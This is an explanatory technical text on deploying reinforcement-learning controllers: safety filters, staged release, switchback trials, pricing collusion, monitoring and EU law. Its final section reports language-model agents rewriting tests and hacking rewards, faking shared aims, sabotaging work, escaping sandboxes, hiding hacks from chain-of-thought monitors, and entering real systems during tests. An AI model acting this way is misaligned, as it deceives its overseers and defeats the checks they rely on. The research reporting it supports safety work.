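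Oh and colleagues tested a version without optimisation. Their filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy that tries to bring a car to a safe stop. It allows the action if the simulated car stops safely within a fixed number of steps. In two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs each, this filter prevented every breach, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of policies trained without a filter. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some breaches. The first filter presumably used the same simulator as the tests, so its forecasts had no reality gap.

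### Fallback and handover

A fallback controller takes over completely instead of adjusting individual actions. One common design is Simplex, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes as replacing an unsafe action with a safe one while the system runs. The existing timer or rule-based controller is often a natural fallback because operators already trust it.

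The fallback has to take over while it can still recover. If residual heat in the heating element warms the tank by another 3°C after it switches off, the fallback has to take over at 82°C to keep the tank from exceeding 85°C. A wide permitted range also allows poor service. In production mode, the Darmstadt fallback acted only below 45°C or above 85°C, although the target was 70°C.

Handing control back to the policy can cause repeated switching. If the policy resumes as soon as the tank drops below the threshold and still selects heating, it may push the temperature back over the threshold at its next decision, and the two controllers will alternate every few minutes. The usual remedy is a second, lower threshold for returning control. If the fallback takes over at 82°C, returns control at 77°C and cools the tank by one degree per three-minute step, it keeps control for at least 15 minutes.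 The fallback also needs up-to-date internal values. Otherwise, a PID controller that has been adding up errors while it had no influence on the plant may start with a large, sudden correction.

Filters can cause a smaller version of the same problem, called *chattering*, in which the policy keeps proposing a forbidden action, the filter keeps correcting it, and the commands jump back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced chattering by having the filter anticipate the policy's next two proposals instead of only the next one.

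### When no action satisfies every limit

Limits can conflict. For example, a heat and power unit may have to run for another two hours when the tank is already at its temperature limit and demand has stopped. Any action then breaks either the temperature limit or the minimum run time. A filter that only searches for the closest permitted action will find none, so the operator must decide in advance which limit to break. In this case it should be the minimum run time, since stopping early only adds wear.

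Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, gave an energy limit priority over comfort. A grid operator can ask a building to use less energy than usual over several hours, for example 30% less. The filter divides the remaining energy by the remaining time and caps the heating at that rate plus a tolerance, which shrinks towards the end of the period. With 3 kWh and six hours left, the rate before the tolerance is added would be 0.5 kWh per hour.

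The test simulated a bedroom for a month, using a model trained on data from a real building. The filtered policy met every request, while the unfiltered policy missed some even though its reward penalised this. With the filter, discomfort rose from 100.56 to 103.56 degree-hours and the cost from 18.07 to 19.42 Swiss francs. These increases are modest, but Jüni and colleagues warn that such requests may be unsuitable in extreme weather, when discomfort can increase.

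If the limits can't be ranked so simply, the filter can search for the least harmful action. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict the worst harm that would follow each action, and a second to use those predictions to correct the policy's proposed actions. In one task, a humanoid robot had to keep out of an area that might contain a person, even after a hard push. It learned to fall away from the area when it couldn't both stay upright and keep clear. In runs where every tested controller entered the area, the filter reduced the average depth of intrusion by about 40% compared with no filter.

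Other designs relax the limits or switch to a fallback. The drone's filter could exceed a limit at a high penalty, so it always returned an action. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a learned fallback policy acts whenever a search finds no action that the filter classifies as safe. Both designs keep the system running, but neither guarantees that it stays within the limits.

### Measured safety and lost performance

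Zhang and colleagues also measured how much filters reduce performance when safety is achievable. They ran each controller 4,096 times on a simulated humanoid that had to follow walking commands without entering protected areas.

| Controller | Runs without a breach | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Barrier, moderate setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
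| Barrier, least cautious setting | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The learned filter reduced the return by only 3%. A well-tuned barrier had almost the same return, with about 12 breaches compared with the learned filter's two. In the harder task with pushes, the learned filter avoided a breach in 85.45% of runs and the most cautious barrier in 84.52%, but the learned filter's return was 31% lower. A simple barrier is therefore worth trying before a learned filter, which has no formal guarantee.

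Evidence from real machines is more limited. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a barrier filter for real robots that works with already trained policies. The filter substantially reduced constraint breaches and failures that damage hardware, but also somewhat reduced task performance. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both demonstrated their policies on a real humanoid but did not report failure rates.

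The drone experiments provide figures for tracking performance in real flights, but not for breaches. Each policy was trained in simulation and then flew a figure of eight five times with the filter on. Out of a maximum return of 375, a policy trained without the filter averaged 263.5 and one trained with it averaged 316.1. However, a policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaches reached 311.7 and gave smoother commands. Penalising breaches therefore achieved most of the gain without filtering during training.

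### Should the policy train with the filter?

Adding a filter after training is simpler. It works with any existing policy, and engineers can add it or change a limit without retraining. Training can also be faster. But because the policy was trained without the filter, the filter may have to correct it repeatedly. In a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues found that, with the filter on, a policy trained without it earned a reward of 8.96, compared with 19.20 for one trained with it.

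Using the filter during training also prevents most breaches while the policy learns, which matters if it learns on real equipment. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not reduce final performance. If a filter changes only actions that would make a failure possible, every safe action remains available, so the best policy in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, does as well as the best policy that never breaches the limit. The proof requires a perfect filter, safe starting states and training that finds the best policy. A filter that blocks safe actions can still reduce performance.

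The filter hides differences between unsafe actions. If the limit is 6 kW, proposals of 7 kW and 20 kW both become 6 kW and receive the same reward, so the reward does not favour the smaller excess. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The common remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared correction, which is 1 kW² for the 7 kW proposal and 196 kW² for the 20 kW proposal.

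They also compared two ways of including the filter. Engineers can treat it as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or as the last layer of the policy, so that training accounts for how each correction depends on the proposed action. For policies without randomness, the second approach often failed to converge until the researchers added a remedy for aliasing. With the remedy, it matched or beat the first approach but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Treating the filter as part of the environment is therefore the sensible default.

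The more serious objection is that the policy may come to rely on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this in simulation by switching the filter off after training. The return, which did not count breaches, had a maximum of 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for breaches | 210.3 | 222.2 |
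| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The policy that performed best with the filter was nearly useless without it. A stronger penalty on corrections removed this dependence on average and reduced the return by less than 2%, but results without the filter still varied widely.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task. Policies trained with only the filter reached the goal in 98.8% of tests with it and 38.7% without it, worse than the 51.4% for policies trained with no safety measures. Training with both the filter and a safety penalty raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7%. But training with the penalty alone achieved 91.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. When training included random disturbances, the difference was larger, at 91.7% with both and 87.6%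 with the penalty alone.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with both can run without a filter, which is useful on robots whose sensors are too noisy for one. For most plants, the filter seems worth keeping, since it raised success from 92.7% to 99.0% in the same test. If the filter fails, control should pass to the fallback controller, because the policy may never have learned to operate safely alone.

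A policy trained with a filter can also learn to exploit the filter's errors. For example, if heating beyond the limit saves money and the filter's model underpredicts heating only when the pump runs slowly, the policy may learn to run the pump slowly. Engineers should therefore vary the filter's errors during training, as they would other uncertain parameters, and check the real temperature separately from the filter's prediction. They should also log every correction, since a sudden rise may be an early sign that the plant has changed.

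## Releasing in stages and watching for divergence

A safety filter can keep the heat store below 85°C while the policy it constrains loses money every night. Only live operation shows whether the policy is better than the timer it replaces, so operators should hand over control in stages and decide beforehand what would make them take it back.

### Four stages and their exits

In silent running, the policy receives live readings and records what it would do, while the old controller still runs the system. This exposes missing readings, late decisions and proposals that the filter would block. Like the old logs, silent running can't show the results of decisions that the timer never makes.

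Next, the policy advises people who can accept or reject its proposals. After that it controls a small share of the operation, and then progressively larger shares. For an operator with 500 heat stores, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | In charge | Advance if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, 4 weeks | Timer | All decisions arrive on time and the filter would block under 1% of them | Engineers can't explain a proposal |
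| Advice, 8 weeks | Caretakers | Caretakers accept most advice and flats stay warm | Caretakers keep rejecting advice for the same reason |
| 25 buildings, one winter | Policy | The whole bill falls by at least 3%, with a 95% interval above zero | Any tank passes 85°C, or the bill is 5% higher over four weeks |
| 100 buildings, then all | Policy | The saving persists at each size | As above, or the local grid's peak load rises |

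Engineers should write the criteria first because, after a year of work on a policy, they can easily attribute a bad month to the weather. Repeated checking also produces false successes. If two controllers are equally good and engineers test the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level, they have about a 19% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at least once. They should therefore fix the number of checks or require stronger evidence at each one. Safety criteria should instead trigger at the first breach, since a false alarm only means using the timer for a few days.

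Switching back to the timer also needs testing. The timer has to stay installed and maintained, and someone should practise the handover with a full tank, a condition the timer has never operated in.

### Advice on a drilling rig

*Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls* (Whitfield, 2026) describes an advisory system at Patterson-UTI, a drilling contractor. Running too many generators on a rig wastes fuel, while running too few may interrupt drilling. In 2022 the company developed a rule-based system that could shut down surplus generators automatically. It relied on recent power readings, so it sometimes shut one down just before the load rose again. Drillers then had to wait for a restart, and many disabled the automatic shutdowns.

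The replacement is a deep Q-network trained on two months of data from each of 104 rigs. In simulation, the engineers compared several versions of the network against the old rules on the average number of generators running, the number of changes per day, and how often demand in the next five minutes would have exceeded the available power. Every version beat the rules on at least one measure, and some beat them on all three. On the rig, the network's recommendations appear as pop-ups that the driller can accept or dismiss.

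In field trials, the number of generators running stayed about the same, while shutdowns, alerts and ignored advice all decreased. This suggests better timing, but it isn't evidence of a fuel saving. The published chart compares periods before and after the change, so differences in the drilling work could explain part of the decrease. Drillers also had fewer alerts to ignore, so the share of advice they accept is a better measure than the number they dismiss.

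Rejected advice is useful because the driller may know something the policy can't observe, such as what the crew is about to do. Acceptance is weaker evidence, since a busy person may click "accept" out of habit. Some systems have to skip this stage because they make decisions too quickly for a person to approve, such as a ride-hailing match every two seconds.

### Alternating controllers in time

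A trial can give the new policy to some units and the old controller to others, unless there is only a single plant or two dispatchers share the same drivers. In those cases, the alternative is a *switchback* trial, in which the whole system alternates between controllers. DiDi switched every three hours, and the commercial cooling trial switched daily. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the idea to studies from around 1940 that alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured their milk.

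The main problem is *carry-over*, where each controller starts from the state the other one left. Suppose the heat store costs €8 a day if the new policy always runs it and €10 if the timer always does. The policy leaves more heat in the tank at midnight than the timer does, and the extra heat is worth 50 cents. If the controllers alternate daily, the timer always starts with the fuller tank and costs €9.50, while the policy starts with the emptier one and costs €8.50. The measured saving is then €1 a day instead of €2.

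If they alternate weekly, only one day in seven has this problem, and the measured saving rises to about €1.86. Discarding the first day after each switch gives the full €2.

Carry-over rarely stops after exactly one day. Hu and Wager assume that it fades at least exponentially, so that after a time b the remaining share is at most

e^(−b/m),

where m is the system's *mixing time*. With a mixing time of eight hours, at most 5% is left after a day. They prove that if the analysis keeps all the data, the error in the estimate can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than the cube root of the trial's length. Halving the error then takes a trial eight times as long. Discarding data after each switch can reduce this to a little over four times.

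However, the discarded hours must be similar to the rest. If every switch happens at midnight and the engineers discard the next six hours, they never measure the cheap hours in which the policy buys its heat. Hu and Wager solve this by choosing the controller for each block of time with a coin toss. About half the time the same controller continues, so the first hours of that block have no carry-over from the other controller. Their corrected estimate includes those hours at roughly double weight to make up for the hours discarded after a switch.

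Long blocks reduce carry-over but leave few independent comparisons. A four-week trial with weekly blocks contains 13,440 three-minute decisions but only four assignments. If each controller gets two weeks, there are six possible orders, so even if the controllers are equally good, the new policy will get the two best weeks by chance one time in six. With five weeks each, the chance of getting the five best weeks falls to one in 252. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) also warns that the number of observations alone doesn't show whether a trial can detect an effect. Engineers who don't know how long carry-over lasts can first measure it using the series of trials that *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes.

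*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carry-over, high switching costs, rapid change, and complex interactions between users or regions as reasons to avoid alternation. A switchback result applies only to conditions like those during the trial, so a December trial provides little evidence about July.

Another option is to compare similar units. Rawat describes a pricing trial on Tmall, which couldn't legally show customers different prices at the same time. The company compared products priced by a learned policy with similar products priced by staff, using the change in revenue per visitor from the year before. It also compared two groups of products under the same pricing policy, which scored 1.00 and 0.99. This check is worth running before any trial, because a large difference between groups treated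 the same way would mean the comparison is faulty.

### Why a small trial can mislead

A policy that works well for a few users may work less well once everyone has it. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, tested a learner that bids for advertisers in Alibaba's product search. Every hour it chooses one of 100 multipliers, and its bid for each search is that multiplier times the predicted chance of a purchase. The aim is to get more purchase value per unit of advertising cost than the platform's usual keyword bids do.

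| Test | Advertisements | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a day not used in training | 10 with no shared keywords | Own purchases | 98.74% |
| Live | The same 10 | Own purchases | 35.04% |
| Live, 5 February 2018 | 1,000 that compete | Own purchases | 6.29% |
| Live, 5 February 2018 | The same 1,000 | Own purchases and everyone's total | 13.01% |

The ten advertisements never bid against each other because they had no keywords in common. If clicks are cheap at four in the morning, one learner can move its budget there and hardly change the price, but a thousand learners doing the same would bid the price up and lose much of the advantage. Similarly, 50,000 buildings charging their heat stores in the cheapest hour could create a new peak on the grid, though a single building has no effect.

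Zhao and colleagues say only that competition "could be" the reason for the smaller gain. The two live tests used different sets of advertisements, and the larger one lasted only one day. Results in the small test varied widely, from a gain of 65.19% to a loss of 9.79%. The simple average of the results is 29.3%, so the published average of 35.04% is presumably weighted.

The evidence for the effect of the shared reward is more convincing because that comparison used the same advertisements on the same day. Each learner's reward also included the total purchases of all advertisers, so taking a sale from another advertiser no longer counted as a pure gain. Sharing the reward roughly doubled the improvement.

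An operator can look for such effects by measuring the gain again each time the policy's share grows. Testing the policy in a whole town is also better than testing it on the same number of drivers or buildings scattered across the country, because the trial then includes their effects on each other.

### Learned prices and competition

Alibaba chose its shared reward deliberately, on a platform that ran all the bidding. Competing sellers' systems may end up cooperating at customers' expense without anyone programming them to.

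The best-known simulation is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020). Two sellers each used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices. They could observe the previous period's prices but couldn't communicate, and each received only its own profit as a reward. The study measured cooperation as

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

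If competition would give a profit of 20, a monopoly would give 30 and the learners earn 28, the score is 80%. The sellers typically scored between 70% and 90%, but the score fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To test whether prices were high only because the learners hadn't yet learned to undercut each other, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually rose back. The learned policies made undercutting unprofitable by punishing it, which is how human cartels sustain high prices.

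The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing, such as more frequent adjustments. In their 2020 working paper, adopters' margins rose by 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In places with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with slow learning.

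Economists disagree about how far the simulations apply to real markets. One objection is that the simulated sellers needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price change an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years, and real demand and competitors would change long before then. Sellers could train in a simulator first, but they would have to guess how their rivals' software behaves.

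The result also depends on the algorithm. The original learners updated only their estimate for the price they had just charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices stayed close to the competitive level if learners also calculated what other prices would have earned and updated those estimates too.

The petrol study avoids the question of speed by measuring real margins, but it can't show how the software set prices. A simple rule that matches a rival's price within minutes could also discourage price cuts. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning did so here. The risk seems greatest in stable markets with few sellers and frequent price changes. A seller in such a market could repeat the forced price cut in simulation before release, then check after release whether its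 margins rise when a competitor adopts similar software.

### What the monitors catch and miss

After release, engineers need several monitors because each has a different blind spot.

| Monitor | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Current readings with the training data | Changes that leave the readings looking normal, such as a new charge on the bill |
| Return | Predicted with realised return | Anything the reward leaves out |
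| Intended metrics | The whole bill, room temperatures and complaints with their targets | Effects nobody measures, and problems that appear before the bill arrives |
| Interventions | How often the filter or fallback acts now with how often it used to | Poor decisions within the limits, and errors in readings that the filter also uses |
| Sensor drift | Each sensor with others or with a physical calculation | Sensors that drift together |

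Tests of detectors for unfamiliar inputs mostly come from image recognition. Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant introduced a detector called ODIN in 2018. In one test, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. A simple detector based on the classifier's confidence let 34.7% of unfamiliar images through, and ODIN reduced this to 4.3%. But the threshold also rejects 5% of familiar inputs, which would mean about 24 false alarms a day for a heat store that makes 480 decisions a day. Engineers would probably wait for several alarms close together before acting, and accept a slower response.

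Some detectors fail completely on particular inputs. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on. Detecting odd behaviour is no easier than detecting odd inputs, and the detectors that Pan and colleagues tested for reward hacking were also unreliable. These results don't predict how well a monitor would work in a heating plant, so engineers should test theirs on recorded and invented faults.

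A fall in return can take a long time to detect. Suppose the difference between predicted and realised savings has a standard deviation of 50 cents a night, and a fault reduces the saving by 10 cents. For the average shortfall to equal three standard errors, the operator needs

n = (3 × 50 / 10)² = 225 nights.

With 225 independent buildings, one night would be enough to detect the fault, but only if all of them had it. The average across buildings would hide a serious fault in one building, and a cold spell could affect every building at once. Leaving a few buildings on the timer helps distinguish the effects of a fault from those of the weather.

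The intervention rate responds faster, since the filter acts as soon as a problem occurs. Engineers should investigate sudden falls as well as rises, because a filter that stops receiving temperatures may also stop making corrections.

Engineers can detect sensor drift by comparing the heat that enters the tank with the sum of the heat that leaves it, the estimated losses and the change in storage. If a thermometer drifts by 0.05°C a day and the alarm threshold is 2°C, the alarm comes after 40 days. By then a tank that seems to be at 85°C may be at 87°C, so the safety margin has to be larger than the alarm threshold.

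A learned policy can also hide drift. The cooling policy that learned to compensate for a badly calibrated thermometer kept the water at the right temperature, so the fault would barely have affected its return. When someone recalibrates such a sensor, the policy may overcorrect until it has retrained.

### Waymo and the freeways

When a monitor finds a problem in one kind of situation, the operator can exclude that situation and keep the rest of the service running. California imposed such a restriction on Waymo's driverless taxis in November 2026. Neither the regulator nor Waymo has attributed the problem to reinforcement learning, so the case is only an example of restricting a deployed system.

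Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo's software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones several times in April and May 2026. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway driving resumed in July.

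On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars continued to run on ordinary streets in California, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

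The restriction covers the whole class of road, although the incidents involved construction zones and police vehicles. This is sensible when a system can't reliably recognise the situations it should avoid. A ban on construction zones alone would have relied on the system to recognise them, which is the ability that had failed. Similarly, if a faulty thermometer causes the heat store's policy to misjudge a nearly full tank, a limit based on that thermometer won't help, but the operator could limit the charging time instead.

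The case also shows how hard it is to decide when to lift a restriction. Two months without an incident may mean that a fix has worked, or that the dangerous situation hasn't come up often enough to test it. The regulator now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is a better criterion than a period without incidents because it requires testing the cars in the situations that caused the problem.

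### Reward reports and EU law

Restrictions, new rewards and retraining can soon make the original documentation wrong. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a reward report that the team keeps updating. It explains what the system optimises and why, which assumptions the designers made, how they evaluate the system, and what has changed since release. For the heat store, an entry might record that the operator added the demand charge in March because peak loads had risen, and that the team expected the peak to fall by 10% and would review the result in June. Later engineers could check whether the change had worked. The report is reliable only if the team updates it honestly, and it can't list a side effect that nobody has noticed.

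Some operators in the European Union will have to keep records by law. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main requirements. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, workforce management and credit assessment.
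- 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, if it is a safety component or the product itself.

A policy could count as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a district heating network or assigns work to drivers according to their individual behaviour. Ordinary stock ordering and advertising bids are not on the high-risk list. The amendment also removed products under the EU's Machinery Regulation from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains.

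Providers of high-risk systems will need automatic logs, human oversight with a way to stop the system, and a plan for monitoring it after release. They no longer have to follow a European Commission template for that plan, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Two provisions of the EU AI Act concern systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. For example, a dispatcher that sends few drivers to a district will record few trips there, and may then learn that the district needs few drivers. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the rules, after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and documented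 them at the first assessment. Nightly retraining within stated limits could continue without a new assessment, while an unplanned change to the reward might require one.

High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital in the Act, a significant change is essentially the same as a substantial modification. But a system released in 2026 may never have had a first assessment, so its provider would have no approved list of changes to rely on. This makes it less clear how much the system can learn before the rules apply, which is another reason to record every retraining and every change to the reward from the start.

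## Applying the method to language-model agents

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that write code, browse the web and do office work. The starting policy is a model that has already learned to write by training on a large body of text. It observes its instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its actions. Its actions are text, and some are *tool calls*, which are commands for a program to do something such as open a file or click a button.

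### The workspace and the grader

Suppose the task is to fix a fault in a hotel's booking website. The training program copies the site's code into an isolated workspace, called a *sandbox*. The model reads files, edits them and runs the site until it reports that it has finished. An automatic grader then runs a set of tests and awards 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The program collects several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the others:

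advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training then applies the policy-gradient method from the first section, with the other attempts supplying the average.

The grader's score is the proxy reward, and the workspace is the simulator. A model hacks the reward if it rewrites the tests so that they always pass. The reality gap appears when the model relies on a program that is missing from the hotel's own server.

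The comparison is limited because a simulated tank is a set of equations, while a coding workspace often runs the same software as a real server. The workspace mostly lacks people and consequences. For example, no guest loses a room when the agent deletes the database. But a wrong network setting can connect the workspace to real systems.

Unlike a heat-store policy, which has no concept of a grader, a language model has been trained on text about tests and can reason about them. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the task, and reports that it increased across safety tests, capability tests and games. It calls a model *reward-seeking* if the model adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts its grader will reward.

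The same network also writes code, answers questions and gives advice, so a habit learned in one kind of task can affect the others.

### Wider effects of learning to cheat

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, standard safety tests could still detect the problem, though Anthropic warned that this could change as models improve.

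In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), trained a model exclusively on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that bad graders can cause serious harm, but a normal training run contains a much smaller share of them.

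Cheating rates vary widely among current models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

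### How a rare hack takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how cheating spreads during training. They trained small language models on programming problems with a deliberately flawed reward. The model received 0.5 if its code compiled, plus 3 if the code passed either the full tests or a weaker check. In one version, the weaker check ran tests the model could write itself; in the other, it used only the examples printed in the problem. One program meant to count the ways to colour a grid hard-coded the answers for three particular grids and returned zero for all others.

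The advantage formula helps explain why such attempts spread. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a hard problem cheats and earns 3.5, while the other 15 fail and earn 0.5. The cheating attempt has an advantage of 3.9. If eight of the others had solved the problem honestly, its advantage would have been only 0.9, the same as theirs. Cheating is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the model can rarely solve.

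This may be why training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier cheating than many other orders. It leaves the hard problems until the end, when there are few honest solutions to reward alongside the hacks. Making more attempts per problem also led to earlier cheating. A hack with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt appears at least once in 15% of groups of 16 attempts, but in 47% of groups of 64.

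### Predicting when it will dominate

Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which the model cheats in at least half of its attempts. A model that cheated more before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner, so they built a simulator of the training process.

SimHack ignores the network's billions of parameters. For each programming problem, it keeps only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities, calculates their advantages and updates the probabilities for every problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

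new shift = shift + step size × (A × shift + b),

where the shift is how far training has moved the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack, relative to "something else". A strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already produced. The term b adds the influence of attempts at other problems, since learning to cheat on one can make cheating on the next more likely. Both depend on the batch, and SimHack learns how from records of real training runs.

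The main test used ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion. It covered eight training recipes, which differed in the order of problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate. The alternative was to run each recipe five times and use the results as the forecast.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
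| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Five real runs did worse because the onset varies widely between runs. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because hacking never became dominant there, in which case the study counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. SimHack also needs far less computing. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49.

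Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the problems. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The models also wrote slightly more honest, correct solutions before the onset. The new orders only delay the onset, so engineers still have to stop training in time or repair the grader.

The forecasts apply to short programming problems answered in a single response, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may learn differently. The target recipes also used the same pool of problems as the reference runs. Most importantly, SimHack learns only from hacks that a detector has labelled, so it can't predict a kind of hack that nobody has noticed.

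### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so engineers can monitor it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading this reasoning can reveal far more cheating than watching actions and outputs alone, even when a weaker model does the reading. Engineers may be tempted to add such a monitor to the reward and penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack.

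Google accidentally did something similar in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

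Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 silent and 888 open. If the total also grew by 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 silent and 801 open. A monitor that detected only open hacks would have shown a 10% drop in hacks, while silent hacks had quadrupled.

This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the small run.

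A policy can avoid a penalty on the visible sign of a fault by correcting the fault or by hiding the sign, and training favours whichever is easier to learn. If engineers penalised the heat-store policy whenever one thermometer read above 85°C, it might learn to keep the water cool around that thermometer and overheat the rest. Discarding every attempt that a monitor catches has a similar effect, because the hacks the monitor misses still receive reward.

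It is safer to use the monitor to find the faulty task and then repair the grader. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many caveats to score well on honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. It also found that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in some of its own runs, so Google's mistake is not unusual.

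### Models that took real systems for a test

The reality gap took an unusual form in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access to it.

In July, Anthropic reported three of the incidents, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It attributed them mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models' reasoning often described the systems as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements to determine what they believed. Its new assessment compared those statements with other evidence.

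| Model | What its reasoning said | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | It clearly called the evidence real in 1% of actions; separate copies, shown each piece alone, did so for 79% |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | It called 31% of the evidence real while investigating; a separate copy called 66% real |
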